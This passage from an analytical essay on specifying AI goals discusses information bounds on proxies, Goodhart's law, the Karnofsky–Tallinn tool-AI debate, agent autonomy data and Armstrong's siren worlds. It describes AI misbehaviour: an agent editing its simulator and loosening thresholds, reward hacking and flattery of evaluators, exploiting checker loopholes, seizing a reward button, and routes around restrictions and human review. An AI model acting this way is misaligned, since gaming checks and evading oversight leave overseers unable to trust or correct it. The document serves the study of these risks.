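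| $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ | A coin that lands heads with probability $x$ |
| $\mathrm{KL}$ | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the first coin differs from the second |

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that what the agent can attain is unrelated to what is good. It also assumes that the proxy depends only on the true goal, so the designer cannot adapt it to the world the agent will operate in.

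The theorem gives a lower bound on the information a proxy needs. A proxy with fewer bits than this bound is certain to fall below the threshold, but one with more bits may fall below it too.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and on average one in a thousand is safe. Each outcome receives one of $L$ labels at random. One label is then drawn at random, and the agent can reach only the outcomes that carry it, so each outcome is attainable with probability $p=1/L$. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw. The agent then learns which label was drawn and picks the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score.

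The proxy therefore amounts to a contingency plan with one entry for each label. If the designer has supplied no information, each entry has a one in a thousand chance of being safe. Raising this to one in two takes at least 4 bits of information about the outcomes with that label. Because the rewards are independent, information about outcomes labelled "red" doesn't help with those labelled "blue", so each label needs its own bits. Four labels require about 16 bits, and a billion labels require about 4 billion. The designer can't reduce the total by concentrating on some of the labels, because each extra bit tends to add less safety than the one before.

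The toy case also requires ignorance to be safer than maximising an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues stipulate this by making a larger share of policies safe than of outcomes. This represents a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves, in which most clumsy behaviour does little damage.

### From half a gigabyte to a billion terabytes

The size of the bound depends on $e$. With $V=0.5$ and $e=0.001$, the KL term is 3.98 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The 0.5 threshold is lenient because it allows an unsafe outcome half the time in the toy case, but raising it to 0.99 only increases the total to about 1.2 gigabytes.

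People could conceivably supply half a gigabyte of information about what they want, though nobody could write that much by hand. Suppose they do it by choosing the better of two outcomes, as people often do when training today's AI systems. Each choice provides at most one bit. At ten seconds per choice, 4 billion choices would take about 5,500 years of full-time work, which several thousand people could finish in a year or two. This assumes that every choice provides a full bit of new information, so the real effort would be greater.

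Marklund and colleagues' figures are far larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the formula to give totals of that size, the KL term has to be about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. With $V=0.5$, $e$ must then be about $2^{-16 \times 10^{12}}$, a decimal with nearly 5 trillion zeros after the point.

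| Baseline $e$ (with $V=0.5$) | KL term, in bits | Total if $p$ is one in a million | Total if $p$ is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 150 kilobytes | 150 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of −8 million | 4 million | 0.5 terabytes | 500 terabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

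The tiny value in the last row is less absurd than it looks, because nearly every possible terabyte of data is noise. If an outcome is a terabyte of logs and requests, outcomes that make any sense are extremely rare. But describing one particular outcome in full takes a terabyte, while the paper's own derivation shows that the KL term depends on the bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, and nobody would mind if most of the details in the logs were different. If only a megabyte of each terabyte mattered, the fourth row would apply. Its totals are about two million times smaller than those in the last row, though 500 terabytes of information about what people want is still far more than anyone could collect.

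Another reason to doubt the largest figures is that the baseline $e$ includes half the standard deviation of the true rewards. If that standard deviation is even 0.1, $e$ is at least 0.05 and the KL term is at most about 1.2 bits. The terabyte figures therefore require nearly all outcomes to have practically the same true reward. That may be reasonable if the outcomes are all equally disastrous, but not if many are somewhat better or worse than others.

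### Do human wants have a short description?

The independence condition is the most questionable part of the theorem. It means that a designer who knows a blackout on Monday is bad has learned nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday would be bad. The rewards have no pattern, so no rule can cover both days. In reality, a short instruction such as "count the minutes that homes spend without power" gives information about a vast number of outcomes.

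The information a safe proxy needs also can't exceed the information in the true goal, because a perfect copy of that goal would be a safe proxy. So if a one-gigabyte program could express everything the designer wants, one gigabyte would be enough, and a calculation that gave an answer in terabytes would have to rest on a false assumption about what the designer wants. Theorem 1 gives enormous figures only when the designer's wants have no description much shorter than an enormous list.

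Marklund and colleagues assume in their later paper that a designer with enough time could in principle specify their own preferences in a language such as Python. This implies that a finite program exists, but it may not be short. The size of the human brain gives a rough limit on its length. A brain has at most about a thousand trillion connections. At a generous 100 bits per connection, that comes to 12,500 terabytes, well below the million terabytes at the lower end of the paper's range. If the state of a person's brain determines what that person wants, the last row of the table can't be right for any individual, although the wants of a large population could take more information to specify.

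This doesn't show that anyone can find the short description. People can't read their goals off their own brains, and a gigabyte program can't serve as X if nobody knows how to write it. The ceiling therefore weakens the theorem as an argument that a safe goal would have to be impossibly long, but finding one could still be very hard.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is a limitation, and they relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They suppose that outcomes fall into known groups, called cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, while the rewards of different cells are independent. The same formula then holds, except that $p$ becomes the greatest chance that the agent could reach any single cell. In the grid example, anyone who learned that one blackout is bad would also know that every other blackout in its cell is bad.

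The paper argues that a cell need not be much easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound need not be much smaller. If the world is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, an agent that can reach the cell can reach every outcome in it, so the cell is no more likely to be attainable than any one of its outcomes. But this depends on outcomes being attainable together. If a cell instead contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the chance that the agent can reach at least one is about 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 4 billion bits to about 6.

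The truth presumably lies between these extremes, but the paper gives no evidence about where. Pessimists can also point out that someone has to draw the boundaries of the cells. "The grid keeps running" would not work as a cell, because it includes futures in which the grid runs but nobody is alive to use it. To make sure that all the outcomes in a cell are equally good, the designer would have to consider everything people care about. Theorem 2 assumes the boundaries are already known and doesn't count the bits needed to draw them, so most of the difficulty may lie in that uncounted step.

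The theorem also requires that what an agent can attain be unrelated to what is good, which is doubtful too. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues observe that people want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. If the outcomes an agent can reach tend to resemble the world that shaped human wants, safe ones may be more common among them than the theorem allows.

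### Fixing the goal before looking at the world

For the rival view, the most important condition is that the designer chooses the proxy without using any knowledge of what the agent will be able to attain. The toy case needs a billion entries only because the designer doesn't know which label will come up. A designer who knew would need only one entry, and the bound would drop from 4 billion bits to 4 bits.

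An outcome test could supply this knowledge, because it shows where a candidate goal leads in the actual world. If one random candidate in a thousand is safe, testers would need about a thousand attempts on average, and recording which candidate passed would take only about 10 bits. The theorem does not apply here, because the goal that passes depends on the world as well as on what people want.

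This helps only if $e$ is not too small. If safe outcomes are as rare as in the bottom rows of the table, no feasible number of random attempts would find one, and the testers would need to start with candidates far better than random. The prediction would also have to cover what a fully capable agent would do, so whoever made it would need to know nearly as much about the world as the agent does. The grid company's simulation tests did not meet that standard, even before the agent edited the simulator.

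Marklund and colleagues see hope in updating the goal while the system operates. They also prove in a third theorem that a suitably limited agent can do better than one that knows nothing, even with a proxy that contains very little information. Their warning applies to a goal that is fixed in advance and then maximised without restraint, as in the claim about X.

The theorem is less informative about what happens as a system becomes more capable, because it assumes an agent that already knows exactly what each of its policies would lead to. It therefore can't show at what level of capability the danger begins. More power to bring about particular outcomes would raise $p$ and lower the bound. If an agent could produce any outcome on request, the designer would need to describe only one good future, and the paper says that even a description of terabytes would not be out of reach. The danger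 in the theorem comes from the gap between what the agent knows about its options and what the designer knew when writing the goal.

### How wrong a proxy has to be

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant formalised Goodhart's law without counting bits. They distinguish four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional variant is statistical, because a search for high scores also selects large errors. In the extremal variant, the search reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the causal variant, somebody changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal, as the grid agent does when it loosens the thresholds. In the adversarial variant, another party exploits the measure for its own ends.

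In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a strict definition under which a true goal and a proxy are "hackable" if the proxy ranks one policy above another that is better by the true goal. Almost every pair meets this definition, and the worse policy may be only slightly worse, so the definition is a poor guide to danger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more demanding standard, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. The survey notes that today's large models learn to look good to their evaluators, for instance by flattering the user or writing at excessive length, and that reward hacking in these models rarely looks like total collapse.

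A proxy can lead to disaster by leaving something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models the true goal as a function of several attributes of the world that people want more of, and the proxy as a function of only some of them. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the attributes compete for resources and the agent can raise its score by taking resources from any omitted attribute still above its minimum. If the minimum is low enough, the true value falls below any given level.

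This fits the grid example better than Theorem 1 does, because the company left out the safety margin and the agent used it up. It also suggests a remedy that needs much less information, since a designer who can list the attributes that matter does not have to describe billions of separate outcomes. The difficulty of writing X therefore depends partly on whether human wants resemble a list of attributes or a table with no pattern.

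Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He objects that the model covers too few kinds of proxy, because a designer might include every attribute but combine them too simply. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) follow up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* by considering proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Some of these proxies score highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction entirely.

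Listing every attribute offers some protection because the agent will not waste anything. It will reach an outcome on the frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. In their model, the result can be bad only if people would be unhappy with some outcome on that frontier. Total failure requires a set of possible outcomes with an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural.

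A proxy can also be almost entirely right. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Switch settings | Value to people | Value on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

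The proxy is wrong about one of the four settings, and a maximiser will choose that one. Cross and colleagues prove that, if people consider no outcome perfect, an error about a single outcome is enough to allow the worst result. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9999 per cent of them and still cause a crash. In a world that varies continuously, a disastrous proxy exists however small the permitted error, because it can match the true goal everywhere except very close to the worst outcome, which it scores highest.

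These results show that disastrous proxies exist, not that designers are likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues say this too, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned. The risk also depends on the kind of check. Someone who tests 20 switches by sampling settings at random will probably miss the crash, but someone who looks for the highest-scoring setting will find it immediately. Looking for the highest-scoring option also exposed the flaws in reward and compression. This is easy with a million settings, but much harder when the options are everything a superintelligent agent could do.

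In the harmful case that Maier and colleagues consider a plausible default, the proxy and the true goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, and in the worst variant the expected true value falls without limit. An unlimited fall can't happen in Theorem 1, where rewards stay between −1 and 1 and the trouble comes from a shortage of information. Under both approaches, developers can't work out in advance how far they can safely optimise a given proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation as a matter of principle.

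### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

None of these theorems mentions human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson, defines "extinction-level Goodhart's law" as the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. This is the weak version, because it doesn't specify whether any real system could optimise hard enough. A quantitative version would have to include how much optimisation is enough to cause extinction. The paper examines what a mathematical model would need to contain to help evaluate the hypothesis, and takes no position on whether it is true.

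They start from a typical argument for the law. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, and a powerful system with an imperfect goal will take resources until people can no longer survive. Restrictions on its actions will not prevent this, because it can get around them. They picture a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could build a second robot, persuade a person to act for it, damage its own cameras so it can't see the line, or rub out the chalk.

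A model can test this argument only if it represents the things the argument refers to. Kovarik and colleagues use the analogy of a rocket that may miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle that question, however exact its mathematics. For extinction, they list these requirements:

- The concepts people care about, such as "human" or "harm", must not be basic building blocks of the model. An agent whose two actions carry the labels "help" and "harm" reveals nothing about how hard it is to define harm.
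- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one way around restrictions. For instance, it might be able to copy itself, influence others who respond flexibly, tamper with restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.
- The modeller must have made a genuine attempt to represent reality.

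Rigorous proofs add another demand, that experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal.

The model behind Theorem 1 allows rigorous proofs but does not meet several other requirements. Its outcomes are items on a list, each with a true reward, so it contains nothing for a machine to dismantle and no restrictions to get around. It therefore can't be used to test whether a badly specified goal would lead a machine to strip the world for resources. The theorem accounts for that danger only by assuming that maximising an unrelated goal is worth almost nothing. It is more informative about the first step of the argument, whether people can specify their values well enough, but its conclusion there depends on the disputed assumption of independence.

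Kovarik and colleagues expect that a model meeting every requirement would be too complicated to analyse, and that experiments realistic enough to replace it might require building the dangerous system. They therefore suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk even if it is real. They suggest splitting the question into parts simple enough to study separately.

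## An AI that reports plans instead of acting: the Karnofsky debate

A system that can't act might be safer to experiment with. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building one that works out the best plan and shows it to people instead of carrying it out. Its designers would not need a perfect goal, because people could reject a bad plan, change the request and run the program again.

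Karnofsky developed the idea in a phone call and about six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn defended the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, while Karnofsky doubted that its work on safe goals would ever matter. They published the whole exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

### The design, line by line

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A traveller enters a destination, and the program compares routes and displays the best one. A traveller who dislikes it can tell the program to take a different road or can choose another destination. The program never drives the car. Karnofsky wrote his own version as a few lines of code, which amount to

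$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\,U_q\big(f(a,D)\big),\quad\text{followed by}\quad\text{report}(a^{*}).$$

In words, the program finds the action whose predicted outcome scores highest on the user's request, and displays it.

| Step | What the program does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Build the goal, $U_q$ | Turns the user's request $q$ into a goal function | Reword the request or add conditions |
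| Go through the actions, $A$ | Takes each action in turn from a fixed list | Decide beforehand what the list contains |
| Predict, $f(a,D)$ | Works out what would follow if someone took action $a$, using a fixed body of data $D$ | Decide beforehand what data to supply |
| Score | Applies $U_q$ to the prediction and keeps the best action so far | Look at other actions that scored well |
| Report | Breaks the best action into parts and displays the predicted effects at different times | Accept the plan, reject it, or change the request and start again |

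Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

Suppose a town asks the program for the cheapest way to stop its river flooding. The program reports that a dam upstream would do it for £40 million. The display also shows that the reservoir would cover a village, so the town adds the condition that nobody may lose their home. On the second run, the program recommends higher river banks, for £60 million. The first goal function was bad, but it did no harm because the program used it for only one run and somebody looked at the recommendation.

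*Tools versus agents*, a post on LessWrong, gives a starker example in which someone asks the system to prevent human suffering and it comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine would carry out the first plan, but a person reading both would choose curing all diseases.

In 2012 Karnofsky made the idea part of a public critique of the Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, which distinguishes a "tool" from an "agent". Both use the data they have to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent performs the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can choose which of the two to build. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an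 instruction to maximise anything.

He added that people could use a tool to try out any goal function before giving it to an agent. That would be an outcome test of X itself. Unlike the power company's simulator, the tool could predict as well as the agent.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including control of the world. He thought it would be safe only if its owner had good intentions and let other people impose checks.

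### Tallinn's objections

When Karnofsky asked which line of the code worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function, which he called "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky's design puts all of the system's intelligence into that function and then treats it as an ordinary calculation. Tallinn had already warned on the phone that a system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. He also asked what the system would do with a really hard question, such as the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP. A system built to answer questions has an implicit goal of getting the answers right, and it might have a better model of physics than its makers do.

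Karnofsky replied that predicting an action does not require taking it. People compare plans in their heads without carrying them out, and computers already apply complicated formulas to large amounts of data without interfering in the world. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to people. This is a good answer for a calculation that runs on fixed hardware and then stops, but it does not show that superhuman prediction can take that form, which Karnofsky mostly assumed.

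Tallinn's second objection was that someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the program asks which packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool's code is unchanged, but nobody reads its plans any more, so a bad goal function is as dangerous as in any other maximiser.

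Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop was probably trivial. He doubted at first that sending packets would give a program as much power as a well-funded person, but accepted that the opposing arguments were probably correct. His main defence was that somebody would have to choose to add the loop. He said that connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

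Tallinn also expected owners to ask the tool how to improve its own code. He thought improvements would be easy to find because evolution had produced human intelligence only recently, from awkward materials, and had selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking. Karnofsky answered that evolution had millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which the program would lack. A chess program can teach itself in simulation because its makers know all the rules, but nobody has a perfect simulation of the world. He also thought that the owner of a tool clever enough to improve itself would first ask it for medicines or weapons. In 2012 he added that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and still be a tool.

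Finally, Tallinn argued that rival groups would face strong pressure to improve their systems' predictions, to sabotage one another, and to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought the first reckless owner would probably win before the competition mattered. In the 2012 critique he said that a programmer greedy enough to release an agent would not apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security against such people. Writing for the Institute, Muehlhauser (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

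Karnofsky's point about greedy programmers counts against the usefulness of the Institute's research. It does nothing to make the seventh team less dangerous.

### Tallinn's estimate

On 24 June Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as he understood it. Leaving aside other disasters, Karnofsky would have to be at least 99 per cent sure that the first general AI would be a reporting tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all this below 10 per cent simply because so many conditions had to hold at once, and probably below 1 per cent given the other evidence.

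If the three conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7 per cent to reach Karnofsky's supposed figure. Tallinn's figure of 10 per cent would require 46 per cent for each, and his figure of 1 per cent would require 22 per cent. But the conditions are not independent. Developers cautious enough to build a tool would probably also be cautious about how they used it, so multiplying the probabilities as if the conditions were independent makes the scenario look less likely than it is.

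Tallinn agreed that a tool of this kind was possible. His estimate covers the whole course of events, including what the owners would do, so it does not measure how well the tool would work as an outcome test if careful people used it.

Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought their disagreements came from differing intuitions about how people would use AI and from philosophical questions, such as how to act on low probabilities, and had little to do with computer science. Tallinn saw little value in analysing this further, since they had already found a concrete point of disagreement. Karnofsky's diagnosis fits the objections about the outer loop, self-improvement and rivalry, which are all forecasts of what an AI's owners would do. It fits the objection about the prediction function less well, because whether a superhuman predictor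 can work without side effects is a technical question.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) answered the 2012 critique with technical objections in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He says the design has four "magical" parts, meaning parts whose workings nobody has explained: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts consequences, a planner that finds a good plan without trying every possible one, and a function that explains the plan to the user.

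Karnofsky's code has no real planner, because it goes through every possible action. Even Google Maps can't check every possible route. Any workable program has to search selectively, so the plan it finds depends on the search method as well as the goal. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate exactly what each turn does, but it still took researchers about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new programs, and an unaided brain could not have matched those programs however fast it ran. A planner that outdoes humanity would therefore have to write programs too.

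This undermines Karnofsky's picture of the tool as human prediction running on better hardware. It does not show that the tool must rewrite itself, and Yudkowsky points out that people solved the cube without modifying their own brains. A planner could presumably write and run programs inside a sealed computer. Its owners would have to make sure none of those programs affected anything outside it, and Karnofsky's code contains nothing to ensure this.

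The explaining function causes more trouble. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool reports that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check the claim by reading. They could make the protein and test it, but they couldn't test a plan for the whole world in a laboratory first.

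An obvious remedy is to require that the plan be understandable to the user. Yudkowsky objects that someone must then define "understandable" as a formula. In his rough version, the program models the user's beliefs, predicts how each possible explanation would change them, and picks the one that brings those beliefs closest to the truth. Such a program chooses its words for their effect on a person, so it is already acting on the world.

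He illustrates the danger with an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. Changing what the program scores produces other failures. If it scores how good the final result is, it may say something false that leads the user to that result. If it scores the user's happiness, persuading the user to take drugs could earn a high score.

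Karnofsky's code as written does not have this flaw, because it scores only the action, assuming somebody carries it out, and not the report. In a comment below Yudkowsky's post, Karnofsky specified that the tool should display its plans by a fixed procedure that uses no goal function. Nothing in such a program would favor a report that frightens the patient. The example therefore applies only if a fixed procedure can't make a superhuman plan readable, so that the program has to choose its explanations by their effects.

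Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think a fixed procedure would work poorly. Every plan has too many effects to list, so the display has to pick out the important ones. He imagines two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If nothing in the program marks music as valuable, the display may omit the loss. In the flooding example, the town could object to the dam only because the program classed the drowned village as an effect important enough to display. Designing the display therefore involves some of the same difficulty as writing X.

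The display is easier to get right than X, though, because it only has to include everything people might care about, whereas a goal function also has to weight those things against each other. Cross and colleagues found that wrong weights can ruin a proxy even when it leaves nothing out. Users could also ask a tool about any effect they had in mind, but this would not help with effects that nobody thought to ask about.

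Yudkowsky ended his objections with a challenge. He would ask anyone who offered a specification to make its vague parts mathematical, and once the design was clear enough, he would show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He wanted a judge because inventors usually answered that this was not what they had meant. He named Hutter as a rare exception who had specified his design exactly and come to accept that it would seize its reward button.

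Karnofsky responded in the comments by proposing a version of AIXI. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. It would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe and desirable, then put it into effect by other means. They could automate more of the process as they gained confidence in the results.

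Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was the wrong starting point. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its input, and nothing in them is labelled "house" or "person", so no fixed procedure could print what they imply about the world. Its goal, too, can refer only to its input. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how to write a version of AIXI that would pursue even a very simple goal outside its input, such as making "gliders", small moving patterns in a simulated universe called Life.

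Karnofsky said that he had used AIXI only for precision. He added that Google Maps also works from limited inputs, and that its route map makes the result clear even though he couldn't follow the calculations. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a brain, and that the film recommender that won the Netflix Prize blended 107 algorithms, which made the reasons for its recommendations much harder to find. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good interfaces for finding them.

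The exchange didn't settle whether every exact specification fails. Yudkowsky offered to find the flaw in each one but didn't prove that there always is one, and AIXI failed before the choice of goal came up. In one respect he was less pessimistic than Karnofsky, who put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even for an agent with a carefully checked goal. Yudkowsky thought that human wishes were complicated but not infinitely so, and wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. An outcome test that people could trust would remove much of that penalty, so their disagreement about X depends largely on whether anyone can build a trustworthy display.

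### Tools that became agents

Within a few years, Karnofsky saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he still thought it had potential. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that he had once suspected experts ignored the Institute's worries because of something like the tool–agent distinction, but found that no established field was studying the risks. A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also makes it very hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions.

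AI systems now both answer questions and act, so some of the forecasts can be checked. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. They write that a single chat product, ChatGPT Agent, can either answer a question or use websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real effects. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Two of the five browser agents leave users no easy way to intervene before the task is finished. Six of the 30 products include agents that start when triggered by an event such as a new email and work with nobody involved during the task.

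Tallinn was therefore right about the outer loop. Developers connected systems that produced answers to software that acts on them, because customers wanted the work done. Yudkowsky had predicted this too. When Karnofsky claimed that nearly all software advises people, Yudkowsky gave counterexamples, including stability control in cars and programs that trade shares in microseconds. But Karnofsky was right that designers can separate planning from acting. Many of the same products can stop after presenting a plan, so the technology didn't require developers to remove the person.

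Later evidence also supports Tallinn's point about time spent waiting for people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which then asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. Of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public developer interface, 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks, where review would presumably matter more.

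In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, so an automated check now reviews each action in place of the user. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, which is the reason Tallinn had foreseen.

Competition also works much as Muehlhauser feared. In a recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that if everyone worried about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would fill the gap. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said Karnofsky had already joined Anthropic.

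The figures on human review matter most for the rival view, which relies on people noticing bad plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission request during a coding session, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. In ordinary use, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, human review is a poor safeguard if it fails more than four times in five.

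Karnofsky's tool, however, would have shown a whole plan with its predicted consequences rather than asking for permission one command at a time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual requests for permission. Part of the gap must exist because most single commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan merely because they would prefer another. The gap is still some evidence that people think harder about a plan than about its separate steps.

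Tallinn's forecast about self-improvement has come partly true. He expected AI developers to use early systems as programmers to build later ones, and Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, with auto mode as the default. Karnofsky expected developers to ask for improvements and consider each one before adopting it. Developers still decide what to release, but they no longer approve every action the AI takes.

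The evidence on the prediction function is less direct. No system has turned the planet into computing hardware, but agents don't work the way Karnofsky described either. He assumed a fixed body of data and a calculation that ends before anyone acts. Today's agents gather information by running commands and visiting websites, then decide what to do next. They often can't show a complete plan at the start because they haven't yet learned what they need to know. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes a further problem with systems that only answer questions: changing the world can make it easier to predict. A system rewarded for accurate answers could gain by steering its users towards easy questions.

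One of Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts now looks much less mysterious, because language models can usually work out what a user means by an ordinary request. But they do this without building a goal function that anyone could read, so there is no exact formula to which his challenge could apply. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in the 2011 phone call and suggested that the Institute's whole framework might not apply to what actually happened. He was at least partly right about language models.

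If somebody wrote X down exactly, a tool would still be a better way to test it than letting an agent act on it. The outer loop and the pressure from rivals are reasons to expect people to stop using the tool this way, but they don't make its predictions wrong. Yudkowsky's objection to the display is more serious because it applies even to patient, well-intentioned users. Anthropic's figures don't settle that objection, because they show how often people reject plans, not how often they would recognise a dangerous one.

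## Choosing a future by inspecting candidates

Yudkowsky doubted that any display could show people everything they care about in a plan. Suppose one could, so that people could examine a description of any possible future in as much detail as they liked and accept only a future that passed their inspection. This would be the strongest form of outcome testing. Nobody would have to write down the true goal, because people would only need to recognise a good future when they saw one. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 LessWrong post, that this can still end in disaster, because a wide enough search will also find bad futures that look good enough to pass.

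### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong begins with a hostile superintelligence confined so well that it can only propose futures, each with a plan for bringing it about. It looks for a "siren world", which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. The values, questions, measurements and hunches of the people inspecting its proposals are together far simpler than a universe, so there is plenty of room for suffering that they never find. The future might even seem strange at first, then gradually appear to teach the inspectors what their values really are, settling each doubt as it arises.

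Armstrong then drops the assumption that a hostile machine is involved. A siren world is a possible future whether or not anybody designs it, so a search through all possible futures would still reach it. The search would also reach "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for an inspector's approval. One looks after happy people who live as they please. The other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. The puppets would probably win, because people who are really happy don't spend all their time showing it. A search for the highest score therefore maximises the inspectors' approval, regardless of what the people who set it up wanted.

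Mathematicians have seen this happen on a small scale with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by repeatedly rewriting programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the system sometimes exploited loopholes in the programs that checked its work. For example, a checker might test a function only at certain points when the problem requires it to be positive everywhere. AlphaEvolve exploited these loopholes because it kept whatever scored well, not because it intended to deceive anyone.

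One of Armstrong's readers suggested publishing the full design of each future so that other people and other AIs could check whether its inhabitants were puppets. This would detect the puppets, but Armstrong counts every method of checking as part of the inspection, so adding a method only changes which bad futures can pass.

### How far to search

The danger depends on the size of the search. Suppose one possible future in a million is good, one in a billion is bad but looks better than any good one, and the inspectors reject all the others. The search draws futures at random and picks the one with the highest score.

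| Futures searched | Good ones expected | Deceptive ones expected | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000 | Practically zero |

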